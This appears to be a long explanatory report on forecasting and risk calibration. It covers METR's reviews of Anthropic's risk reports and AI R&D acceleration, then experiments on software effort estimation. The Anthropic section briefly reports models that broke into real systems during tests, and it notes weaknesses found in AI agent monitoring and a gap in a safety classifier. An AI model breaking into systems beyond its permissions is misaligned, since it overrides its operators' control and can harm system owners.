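METR had much less access when it reviewed the August report's chapter on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a right of veto can still bias the public record, because readers may never learn of a review that a company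 blocked.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR based its verdict about the July models on a much larger investigation of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

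Most of the team concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether an answer is right. The estimate depends partly on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
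|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Its overall range is sensibly wider than the interval, but METR attached no probability to that range, so its calibration would be hard to judge even if the true figure became known.

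A twofold acceleration by METR's measure doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic has met its threshold. Anthropic's threshold is measured against the fastest sustained rate of past progress, whereas METR used a period that included a relatively slow stretch for the company, which makes the later acceleration look larger. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted evidence, still read the results as showing that the company had crossed the threshold.

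The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. If the pace of progress doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

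Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounted for less than half of that acceleration. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. If AI helps them produce more ideas, their company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and some of the extra progress should be credited to that computing power. This argument is reasonable, but the incentive doesn't show how much computing power Anthropic bought, and the argument leaves open how to count computing power that the company would not have bought without AI.

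### Why workers can speed up more than progress does

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work, with an average speed-up of about 12 times from the company's most capable internal model. The previous section gave good reasons to distrust such answers, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But a twelvefold speed-up in people's work could be compatible with a twofold speed-up in progress.

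Cotra shows this with a simple model in which research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments:

speed of research = √(labour × computing power)

If computing power stays the same, labour has to increase fourfold to double the speed of research. Research is only one source of progress, since companies also train models with more computing power. Cotra therefore estimates that research would have to go two to three times as fast to double overall progress, which would take four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that labour might now need to increase about tenfold.

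That is close to the staff's answer of 12, but the agreement only weakly supports either figure, because the model's result depends heavily on its assumptions and the staff voted in the polls by clicking emoji. If computing power for experiments also grew faster, as Tadepalli argues, a much smaller increase in labour would be enough.

### How much can outsiders check?

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions and lists the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But readers can't see how strongly the missing evidence supported those conclusions, and METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

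Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is informative because he could see the evidence, but it doesn't replace a check by someone outside the company.

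METR disclosed some possible sources of bias. It took no payment for the work, but one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. During the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, and METR reached no conclusion on that question.

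Outside experts weren't well calibrated about the acceleration of AI R&D either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's assessment.

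On this question, the company's own researchers seem to have made better estimates than outsiders did. Their private figure in August was close to the one METR reached in November, but Anthropic's public account was less accurate. A reviewer who can compare the private and public versions can find this kind of problem, even if they are no better than the company at estimating the risk.

### Corrections the company made itself

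Anthropic has also corrected some of its assessments. In August it raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It made the change partly in response to evidence that its earlier assumptions had been wrong.

A second correction concerned Anthropic's risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is's blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter for detecting dangerous content. It revised the rating as a result, though the new one was still no higher than "low".

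The gap lasted longer than the time between the two reports, so it must have begun before the February report. Anyone who relied on the earlier rating was therefore relying on a safeguard that had not worked as the company believed. An outsider who read only the earlier report could not have discovered this.

Both changes were upwards, but that doesn't prove that the company's ratings are generally too low. More capable models can bring higher risks, so an accurate rating may be higher for a new model than for an old one. The classifier correction is stronger evidence of an error because it changed the assessment of a past period.

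According to the blog post, the rating for automated research stayed at "low" in August, though METR summarised the February conclusion for Opus 4.6 as "very low". The two reports covered different models, so both descriptions may be right. Anthropic was less confident in the August rating because its models had reached the top scores on its best tests. Those tests can still show that a model is capable, but they can't measure how much more capable the next one is.

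Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed faster. In early November, it told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a document dated 9 November which said that the company didn't consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

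Zinner points out that both November statements can be true. The first was about a single model, and the second was about the company's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Either observed or expected acceleration can meet the threshold, and Anthropic said it had relied on expectations rather than on what it had seen from current models.

The November statement therefore doesn't settle whether METR was right about July. But someone who read the public report in August would have had little reason to expect the company to declare the threshold met within three months. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. An out-of-date assessment could therefore soon be badly wrong.

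### Other AI companies

METR has also assessed risks at other companies, but those assessments provide less evidence about how well the companies judge their own risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the rating it gives is METR's own. Learning whether the companies had been overconfident would require comparing that rating with estimates they had made beforehand.

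As part of that work, a METR researcher tested the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. METR (2026) says the researcher found weaknesses that current models would have great difficulty exploiting. Bot Mutiny also mentions a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this. Neither result shows how likely the company thought such weaknesses were before the test.

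METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 came closer to a review of the company's own claims. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model, and that the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. METR's conclusion therefore depended partly on OpenAI answering accurately.

These assessments can't show whether Anthropic's risk estimates are better or worse than its competitors'. Anthropic's mistakes are easier to find partly because it has published long reports and let METR compare some of them with private evidence. A company that published only a brief claim of low risk would give reviewers less to dispute, even if its estimates were worse.

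## Do risk lists, feedback and training make engineers better calibrated?

Most attempts to improve developers' calibration by changing how they think have had little effect, or an effect that researchers measured only on the same day. Longer lists of risks may even make developers more optimistic. The best evidence is for a short course in probability, but the people who took it were forecasting political events rather than their own projects.

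All these remedies rely on people making better judgements, without changing the question they answer or the data they use.

### Longer lists of risks

Developers often list what could go wrong before estimating a task. Jørgensen's *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* describes four experiments in which people who made longer lists tended to be more optimistic, though listing risks ought to make them more cautious. In each experiment, he randomly assigned participants to list only the most important risk or the three most important, or to a group that was free to list more.

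In the first three experiments, developers then estimated the effort needed to build a small web-based system and the chance that the project would succeed, where success required a reasonably accurate effort estimate. In the fourth, project managers at a conference judged whether the next year's conference would succeed.

| Participants | Average number of risks (short list, long list) | Median estimate in hours (short, long) | Median chance of success (short, long) |
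|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers in Ukraine | 2.5, 3.0 | 160, 150 | 80%, 80% |
| 49 developers in Vietnam | 1.0, 3.4 | 120, 80 | 80%, 85% |
| 50 developers in Poland | 1.0, 4.1 | 316, 200 | 70%, 80% |
| 29 project managers in Norway | 2.9, 7.9 | not asked | 55%, 70% |

Nobody built the system in the first two experiments, so the lower estimates were not necessarily worse. But four companies had already built essentially the same system used in the third experiment, with a median effort of about 700 hours. The developers with short lists estimated less than half that, and those with long lists less than a third. A lower estimate is harder to meet, yet the developers with long lists were also more confident of staying within 25% of their estimates. Three of the four companies had overrun by much more than 25%.

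Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant. If longer lists had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large, in the direction Jørgensen expected, between 5% and 30% of the time. The results are stronger evidence when combined with a standard method, which reduces that figure to about 2% for the four confidence results and 6% for the three effort results. An earlier experiment by Sanna and Schwarz, which Jørgensen cites, also found that students who listed twelve ways to fail an exam expected to do better than those who listed three.

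One possible explanation is an illusion of control, in which people who have spent time thinking about risks feel more able to manage them. In the first three experiments, a larger share of the developers with long lists rated their competence as good or very good (74% against 64%, 79% against 60%, and 76% against 68%). In the first experiment, the two groups had given themselves similar ratings beforehand.

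People may also give too much weight to the last risk they think of, which is usually a minor one. In the third experiment, developers with long lists rated 15 of their 25 first risks as highly severe, but only three of their last ones. Struggling to think of another risk may also make a project seem safe. Jørgensen could not tell which of these explanations was right.

The experiments don't show that listing risks is harmful in general, because the systems were simple, the developers estimated them immediately after making their lists, and the longer lists rarely revealed anything important. In the first experiment, the whole exercise typically took 10 to 20 minutes. Jørgensen still considers thorough work on risks essential.

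Jørgensen suggests first estimating the effort without major problems, then adding the expected extra effort from each risk and a buffer for unknown ones. Suppose a task would normally take 200 hours. A 30% chance of a problem that takes 100 extra hours adds 30 hours, and a 10% chance of one that takes 200 adds 20. A 40-hour buffer brings the estimate to 290. Each new risk then raises the estimate, however safe the developer feels. Jørgensen had seen experienced managers work this way but had not yet tested whether it made their estimates more accurate.

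### Imagining that the project has failed

Another way to look for risks is a premortem, in which team members imagine that their project has just failed and then suggest plausible reasons why (Klein, 2007, *Performing a Project Premortem*). The exercise is meant to make it safe for people with doubts to speak up during planning.

Klein supports the method with research from 1989. He says it found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying reasons for future outcomes. But according to *The premortem*, an online summary of the evidence, people in that research gave more reasons but not better ones.

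The same summary describes an experiment by Veinott and colleagues (2010) in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or only its cons. The students then suggested solutions, and confidence rose most among those who had done the premortem. A team that measured its confidence only before suggesting solutions would therefore overestimate the premortem's effect.

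Larger studies also found that premortems lower confidence. In *Problems with Premortems* (2021), Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer report on 2,345 people who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem were less confident, especially compared with people who imagined success. But they were more likely to attribute failure to things outside their control, such as bad luck, and no more likely to act to improve their results.

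These findings may be compatible with Jørgensen's. Everyone in his experiments listed at least one risk, so he compared long lists with short ones, whereas the premortem studies compared imagining failure with doing another exercise or no exercise. Thinking of a few reasons for failure could make people more cautious, while a long search for further reasons could make them feel safer again.

Lower confidence isn't always an improvement, because it can make people who weren't overconfident worse calibrated.

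A premortem might be more useful for rare disasters, where a single missing hazard can make the whole analysis wrong. But these studies measured confidence and the reasons people gave, not whether they found hazards that others had missed.

### Feedback after every task

Gruschke and Jørgensen's *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates* tested whether quick feedback would improve developers' calibration. Five skilled students each did 14 to 18 small programming tasks over five days. Ten hired professionals did five larger tasks, which took 11.5 to 45.5 hours in total.

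Before each task, the developers estimated the effort and gave the probability that the actual effort would fall within each of three ranges around the estimate. They could compare these figures with the actual effort as soon as they finished. For the narrowest and widest ranges, the table compares results from the students' first and last five tasks, and from the professionals' first three and last two.

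| Range around the estimate | Early confidence | Early hit rate | Later confidence | Later hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, within 10% | 50% | 16% | 43% | 8% |
| Students, half to double | 96% | 92% | 96% | 88% |
| Professionals, within 10% | 56% | 7% | 62% | 35% |
| Professionals, half to double | 94% | 60% | 91% | 80% |

The students were no better calibrated at the end than at the start. The professionals were better calibrated, although their confidence had hardly changed. Their hit rate rose because their estimates became more accurate as they got to know the software. They would probably have been as overconfident on an unfamiliar system as they had been at the start.

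Gruschke and Jørgensen judged that three of the five students learned from the feedback, but perhaps only one of the ten professionals. One professional's actual effort was never within 10% of his estimate, but his confidence that it would be was 70%, 80%, 70%, 80% and 70% on the five tasks. If those probabilities had been right, he would have had about a 1 in 900 chance of missing all five times. The professional who did learn lowered his confidence in the middle range from 75% on the first task to 50% on the last, which was closer to his hit rate of 40% for that range.

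The students' interviews suggest how people can fail to learn from accurate feedback. If a task took five minutes longer than the top of the estimated range, they usually still counted the estimate as correct. They often dismissed very large overruns as exceptions with no lesson for later tasks.

The developers who looked at their past errors or hit rates seemed to do better than those who relied mainly on gut feeling. Six of the fifteen developers improved or were among the most realistic by the end. Five of those six looked at their past errors or hit rates, compared with two of the other nine. If strategy didn't matter, a difference this large would arise about 4% of the time.

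Gruschke and Jørgensen conclude that an explicit strategy is important for learning from feedback, but not sufficient. The evidence is weak because they had to classify the strategies from comments, interviews and behaviour. Developers who used explicit strategies may also have been more careful in general.

More feedback may help. The twelve professionals who gave ranges for thirty maintenance tasks did improve. But someone had already finished those tasks, so the professionals may have found it easier to accept that they were wrong.

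For rare disasters, there may never be any feedback to learn from.

### Reviewing what went wrong

Many software teams meet after a project to discuss what they could do better. In *The Impact of Lessons-Learned Sessions on Effort Estimation and Uncertainty Assessments*, Jørgensen and Gruschke (2009) tested an individual version of this with 20 professionals, who all completed the same five tasks. Ten of them, chosen by coin toss, spent at least 30 minutes after each task reviewing their estimate, their confidence and the reasons for any errors.

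The sessions made no clear difference. From the second task onwards, the median estimation error was 50% of actual effort for developers who had the sessions and 49% for those who didn't. Both groups remained overconfident. With only ten people in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit.

Both groups' estimates became more accurate over time, so a company that introduced such sessions without a comparison group could easily have credited the sessions with the improvement.

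The group without sessions seems to be the ten professionals from the feedback study. The tasks were the same in both studies, and so was the group's average confidence in each of the three ranges on the first task (52%, 77% and 96%). The two studies are therefore not independent evidence that professionals fail to learn from feedback.

The developers took the sessions seriously, writing about 1,000 words each. They drew sensible lessons about making better estimates, such as allowing more time for testing and reading the requirements more carefully. But none of them suggested a practical change to how they judged uncertainty, even when their own results showed that they were overconfident.

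Gruschke suggests two reasons in *How much does feedback and performance review improve software development effort estimation?*, a summary of the same experiment. The developers may have cared more about looking like skilled programmers than about estimating well, or they may have overestimated how much they had learned.

In a follow-up experiment, Jørgensen and Gruschke asked 83 other professionals to judge the original developers' estimates for the last two tasks. Each professional saw one developer's record on the earlier tasks. The table shows average confidence divided by the hit rate, so 1 means the two were equal and 2 means people were twice as confident as they should have been.

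| Range around the estimate | Task 4, own work | Task 4, someone else's | Task 5, own work | Task 5, someone else's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10% | 1.79 | 0.86 | 2.75 | 1.71 |
| 60% to 150% | 1.25 | 0.79 | 1.98 | 1.39 |
| Half to double | 1.15 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.09 |

People judging someone else's work were slightly underconfident on the fourth task and less overconfident than the developers on the fifth. This suggests the developers could have used the feedback properly but didn't want to apply it to themselves. However, the 83 professionals were attending a seminar on estimation, which may have made them more cautious, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to judge their own work or someone else's.

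A team could apply this result by showing a colleague a developer's record and asking how much to trust the developer's next estimate. That would take little time, but these experiments didn't test it on an ordinary project.

### Workshops on bias

Another approach is to teach developers about common errors of judgement such as anchoring, where people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant. In one earlier experiment, a client's suggestion that a project would take two months strongly influenced developers' estimates, although the client admitted to having no experience with software.

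Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, studied anchoring among 410 developers in seven countries. They asked some developers whether they had written more than 1 line of code an hour on their last project, and others whether they had written fewer than 200 lines an hour. Everyone then estimated their actual rate. Of the developers, 118 had just attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on biases, including anchoring.

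For their main comparison, the researchers left out three countries where estimates were unusually high or low. Among the remaining 272 developers, the median estimates were:

| | After the question about 1 line | After the question about 200 lines |
|---|---|---|
| No workshop | 10 lines an hour | 100 lines an hour |
| Workshop | 10 lines an hour | 30 lines an hour |

The workshop group was much less affected by the high number, though its estimates still differed threefold depending on the question. Shepperd and colleagues report that estimates were 0.72 standard deviations lower overall after the workshop, which is a fairly large effect, but this figure doesn't measure how much anchoring remained.

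The researchers randomly chose which question each developer answered, but not who attended the workshop, so some of the difference could have come from the companies or countries involved. The workshop attendees also answered immediately after learning about anchoring, when they were most likely to recognise the trick. Shepperd and colleagues did not test them again later, and acknowledge that the effect may not last.

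Nobody knew the developers' true productivity, so the lower estimates may not have been more accurate. The developers were also describing a finished project rather than forecasting a new one. The experiment therefore can't show whether the workshop would improve their effort ranges.

Other studies of bias training have had mixed results. Shepperd and colleagues cite a study in the oil and gas industry in which training reduced overconfidence but not anchoring, and a review in emergency medicine that found no benefit. In software, accounts differ on whether Connolly and Dean's training helped their students set wider ranges.

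Longer programmes are not clearly better. In the Personal Software Process, developers record their time and errors and use the data to improve their estimates. Jørgensen and Gruschke cite independent studies with control groups that found a surprising lack of improvement in estimation accuracy, though one found that students' errors varied less. Some firms sell calibration courses, but there seem to be no published independent tests of whether these help developers with their own projects.

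### An hour of forecasting training

The strongest evidence for training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared volunteers randomly assigned to training with volunteers who had none, with about 210 to 400 forecasters in each of the four years.

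The training took less than an hour. It taught people to check how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates and watch for common biases. It also explained the difference between calibration and discrimination. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters'.

A forecaster who says 90% for events that happen 75% of the time will have an average Brier score of 0.21. Saying 75% instead would lower the score to 0.1875, an improvement of about 11%. The training therefore helped roughly as much as correcting an error of that size, though it improved discrimination as well as calibration.

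The benefit lasted for months. The trained group was ahead at both the beginning and the end of each tournament, which ran for about nine months. But we can't tell from the later tournaments how long one session would have helped, because the project revised its training every year and kept returning forecasters in the same group.

Experience alone improved accuracy less. People who had taken part in an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. But participants who made more forecasts on each question tended to be more accurate, perhaps because they kept up with the news.

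In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which of the principles they had used. Their forecasts were more accurate when they said they had looked at similar past events. This doesn't prove that looking at past events improved accuracy, since forecasters may have done it more on questions where good records existed.

Developers may benefit less from such training. The volunteers were interested enough in forecasting to answer more than 30 questions a year, and in the last two years about two thirds had some graduate education. They also had less personal reason to be optimistic than a developer who wants to look competent or a company that wants to release a product. The tournaments did not test estimates of very rare disasters, because their questions had to have answers within months.

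The table rates how well the evidence supports using each remedy for developers' own estimates.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer risk lists | Median estimates 6% to 37% lower; confidence the same or up to 15 percentage points higher | Weak to moderate: four small randomised experiments with similar results, but only quick estimates |
| Premortems | Lower confidence, but no more action to improve results | Weak: good evidence that confidence falls, but little on accuracy or software projects |
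| Prompt feedback | Three of five students and perhaps one of ten professionals improved | Weak: few people and no comparison group |
| Individual lessons-learned sessions | Median error of 50% with sessions and 49% without; no clear change in calibration | Moderate evidence against a large benefit: randomised and realistic, but only 20 people |
| Asking someone else to judge the estimate | Less overconfidence on both tasks, with slight underconfidence on one | Weak to moderate: 83 people, but not a randomised comparison |
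| Workshop on bias | Gap between the median answers to the two anchoring questions fell from 90 to 20 lines an hour | Weak: many people, but no random assignment to the workshop and no later test |
| Short forecasting training | Brier scores 6% to 11% better over about nine months | Strong for political forecasts, but untested on developers' own projects |

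## Do past data, other question formats and combined judgements work better?

Changing the procedure seems to work better than trying to change how developers think. Developers give more realistic answers when someone else chooses the range. Ranges calculated from past errors contain the actual result about as often as their stated confidence implies, but they have to be much wider. Researchers now use similar procedures to estimate risks from AI, where they have hardly any outcomes to check the answers against.

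### Asking about a fixed range

Managers usually ask a developer for the minimum and maximum effort at a given confidence level. A manager could instead fix the range, for example from half to double the developer's estimate, and ask how likely the actual effort is to fall inside it. The two questions are statistically equivalent, but people answer them differently.

Jørgensen and Teigen (2002), in *Uncertainty Intervals Versus Interval Uncertainty*, tested the fixed-range question with the thirty maintenance tasks described earlier. One group of professionals gave 90% ranges, and the other gave the probability that the actual effort would be between half and double their estimate. Both groups practised on ten other projects first and learned the actual effort after every estimate. Jørgensen, in *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty*, gives the results:

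| Tasks | 90% ranges: confidence | 90% ranges: hit rate | Fixed range: average confidence | Fixed range: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice projects | 90% | 58% | 83% | 83% |
| 1–10 | 90% | 64% | 73% | 67% |
| 11–20 | 90% | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| 21–30 | 90% | 81% | 71% | 73% |

The fixed-range group was well calibrated from the start, while the other group was still nine points short on the last ten tasks.

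Individuals were less well calibrated than these averages suggest. In the individual results Jørgensen published in 2019, two people in the fixed-range group were overconfident by 27 percentage points and one was underconfident by 25. But the average individual gap in that group was only 9 points, compared with 24 in the group that gave 90% ranges.

Jørgensen then tested the question on real projects. Over about 18 months, two Norwegian companies randomly assigned 70 projects to one question or the other. The 47 projects with 90% ranges had a hit rate of 74%. For the other 23, the estimators gave the chance that the project would take more than half the estimate, and the chance that it would take less than double the estimate. Their average confidence was 88% and the hit rate was 87%.

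That match may be less exact than it looks. Someone who is 88% sure of each limit is only about 76% sure that the effort will stay within both, and it is unclear whether the 87% refers to single limits or whole ranges. If it refers to whole ranges, the estimators were about 11 points too cautious. With only 23 projects, chance could also explain much of the advantage over 90% ranges.

Fixed-range questions don't always prevent overconfidence. The ten professionals in the feedback study also answered them and were still overconfident, perhaps because they were forecasting their own work, whereas the maintenance tasks were other people's.

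Jørgensen suggests that the fixed-range question suits the way people remember projects. A manager who recalls that about one project in ten took more than 50% longer than estimated can answer "10%" when asked how likely a new project is to do the same. To give a 90% maximum, the same manager would have to rank past projects by their errors, find the error that only a tenth of them exceeded, and apply it to the new estimate. The fixed range also removes a reason to give narrow ranges, because developers can't look incompetent for the width of a range that someone else chose.

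To find a 90% limit, a planner can ask the developer how likely the work is to exceed each of several numbers of hours. If the developer sees a 30% chance of exceeding 150 hours and a 10% chance of exceeding 200, the limit is 200 hours. The wording should be neutral, since a manager who asks "You don't think it could take more than 170 hours, do you?" is likely to get a "no".

### Contrasting ideal and realistic conditions

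Developers may give low estimates because they imagine a day without interruptions or problems, even when asked for a realistic figure. Jørgensen tested a remedy in *Contrasting Ideal and Realistic Conditions*. Developers first estimated the effort under ideal conditions, then got a reminder that real conditions are different, and then estimated the most likely effort. A comparison group estimated only the most likely effort.

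| Job | Median without the ideal estimate | Median after the ideal estimate | Probable or actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that recommends running shoes | 51 hours | 105 hours | About 100 hours (an experienced company's careful estimate) |
| Copying and binding part of a textbook | 75 minutes | 120 minutes | About 140 minutes (one trial) |
| Software in three releases | 403 hours | 520 hours | About 600 hours (actual) |

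The difference was clear only for the copying job. It was less clear for the shoe program (p = 0.1), and the third experiment had only seven developers per method for each release. But the combined results would be very unlikely if the ideal estimate made no difference (p = 0.002).

Other developers in the shoe experiment estimated for realistic conditions first and then for ideal ones. A quarter of them did not lower their figure the second time, which suggests that they had already assumed ideal conditions in their "realistic" estimate.

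Asking for a minimum first did not have the same effect. In the copying experiment, a third group first estimated a time they had only a 5% chance of beating. Their median realistic estimate was 63 minutes, the lowest of the three groups. The usual request for a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum is therefore no substitute.

This method reduces over-optimism, but the experiments did not measure ranges. Jørgensen also warns that such effects are usually smaller in real projects than in experiments.

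### Calculating the range from past errors

A team that has recorded its estimates and actual effort can use its past errors to calculate an effort range for a new task, instead of judging the uncertainty directly. Jørgensen and Sjøberg describe the method in *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*. The team picks completed tasks whose estimates were about as uncertain as the new estimate, lists the errors, chooses a confidence level and reads off the limits of the range.

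Suppose a team's last ten comparable tasks had these ratios of actual to estimated effort:

1.1, 0.8, 1.6, 1.0, 2.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.0, 0.7, 1.2

Sorted from lowest to highest, they are:

0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6, 2.4

An 80% range leaves a 10% chance at each end. With ten tasks, the lowest and highest ratios mark the bottom and top tenths, so the limits are 0.7 and 2.4. For a new task estimated at 100 hours, the 80% range is 70 to 240 hours.

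This is an 80% range even though it contains all ten past results, because the new task could turn out better or worse than any of them. If it is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking, the chance that it comes neither first nor last is 9 in 11, or 82%. Dropping the two extreme ratios would narrow the range to 80 to 160 hours, but it would then have only a 7 in 11, or 64%, chance of containing the actual effort. By the same reasoning, a 90% range requires at least 19 past tasks.

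The range extends much further above the estimate than below it because the team's past overruns were much larger than its underruns. If every past task had overrun, even the minimum would be above the estimate. The team should then raise the estimate, unless it has good reason to think it has fixed what caused the overruns.

Jørgensen and Sjøberg tested the method on 145 real tasks, which they grouped by size and by how the company had made the estimate. The 90% ranges contained the actual effort 85% of the time and the 60% ranges 58% of the time. The test was slightly easier than real use because the range for each task could use data from tasks the company completed later.

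They also compared the method with the judgement of 13 professionals on five maintenance tasks. The method calculated its ranges from the same professionals' estimates and their errors on earlier tasks.

| How the range was set | Stated confidence | Hit rate | Median relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals' judgement | 90% | 68% | 1.3 |
| Past errors | 90% | 82% | 2.8 |
| Past errors, matched to the hit rate of judgement | 73% | 68% | 1.7 |

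The calculated ranges were better calibrated but more than twice as wide. They still fell short of 90%, probably because each used only five to nine past errors. At the same hit rate (last row), the professionals' ranges were about a quarter narrower than the calculated ones, so they apparently knew something about the tasks that their past errors didn't reflect. A team could start with the calculated range and narrow it only for a specific reason, such as having built almost the same feature before.

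The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Ten ordinary tasks are unlikely to include one of the extreme overruns in a fat tail, so the calculated maximum is a poor estimate of the worst case.

### Remembering past errors is not enough

Teams without records can try to recall how earlier projects went, but they may not use what they remember. Jørgensen and Moløkken had nineteen teams at a Norwegian company estimate the same web project and give a minimum and maximum they were "almost sure" of. Nine of the teams first wrote down how often similar projects had missed their estimates, and by how much.

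Recalling past errors changed only the minimum, which averaged 88% of the estimate in those nine teams and 71% in the others. The average maximum was about the same (146% and 150%). Only three of the nine teams gave a maximum close to the one their recollections implied. One team wrote that 45% of similar projects had taken more than twice the estimated effort, but was almost sure that this project would take at most 20% more than estimated.

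The teams may have believed they were better than average, or they may have wanted to look competent when they had to present their estimates to their managers. Jørgensen and Moløkken recommend that someone with statistical training run the process and ask for a good argument whenever a team's estimate departs from its history. That seems sensible, though they had not yet tested it.

### Reference class forecasting

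Reference class forecasting applies the same idea to whole projects, often using other organisations' results. Jørgensen and Moløkken retell a story from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that shows why people might need it. Members of a team planning a school textbook estimated that the first version would take between 18 months and three years. The leader then asked a curriculum expert in the group how other teams had done. Most of the teams the expert could think of had never finished, and the rest had taken five to nine years. The expert already knew this when the team made its estimates but had not thought to use it.

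To make such a forecast, a planner chooses a class of similar completed projects, collects their ratios of actual to estimated cost, and finds the ratio that matches the risk of an overrun the sponsor will accept. In the dataset of 4,677 IT projects described earlier, 40% went over budget and 10.6% cost more than twice their estimates. A sponsor who accepted a 40% risk could use the estimate unchanged, but one who wanted a risk of about 10% would have to budget roughly twice the estimate.

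A forecast based on past projects depends heavily on which class of projects is chosen. Recent large Danish IT projects overran by 80% on average and smaller ones by 12%, so an agency whose project is near the dividing line could justify either figure. A narrow class may contain too few projects (there were only six recent large ones), while a broad class may include many that are unlike the new project. Someone who wants approval can choose the class with the smallest overruns. Sponsors who expect a reviewer to double their estimates could also submit lower ones to begin with.

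The same problem arises with rare disasters. The range safety officer whom Feynman described used earlier rockets as a reference class for the Shuttle, and NASA officials objected, in effect, that rockets without a crew were the wrong class. The officer's estimate was still far closer to the Shuttle's record than the managers' estimate. A new kind of AI system may not have a reference class with such a long record.

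There is less direct evidence that reference classes make software estimates more accurate. Jørgensen cites a 2008 study in which better use of historical data reduced the tendency to underestimate but did not remove it. The results for ranges calculated from past errors also support the general idea, but those ranges drew on earlier work by the same company or person, which is probably a better guide than other people's projects.

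### Combining several people's ranges

When several people estimate the same project, a manager has to merge their ranges. In *Combination of Software Development Effort Prediction Intervals*, Jørgensen and Moløkken compared three ways of doing this with the five teams that estimated the 2,400-hour project. The example column shows the team whose individual figures appear earlier.

| Method | Example (hours) | Hits, all teams | Median relative width |
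|---|---|---|---|
| Average the minimums and average the maximums | 953–2,123 | 0 of 5 | 0.60 |
| Lowest minimum to highest maximum | 400–4,000 | 2 of 5 | 1.91 |
| Range agreed in discussion | 1,200–2,500 | 2 of 5 | 0.55 |

Averaging failed because nearly everyone's maximum was too low, and averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. Taking the widest span did as well as discussion, but its ranges were more than three times as wide. The comparison covered only five teams and one project, so it shows how the methods can differ but not which is best in general.

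Averaging still helps with single estimates. Jørgensen and Moløkken cite a review of 30 studies from various fields in which the average forecast was 12.5% more accurate than a randomly chosen individual one.

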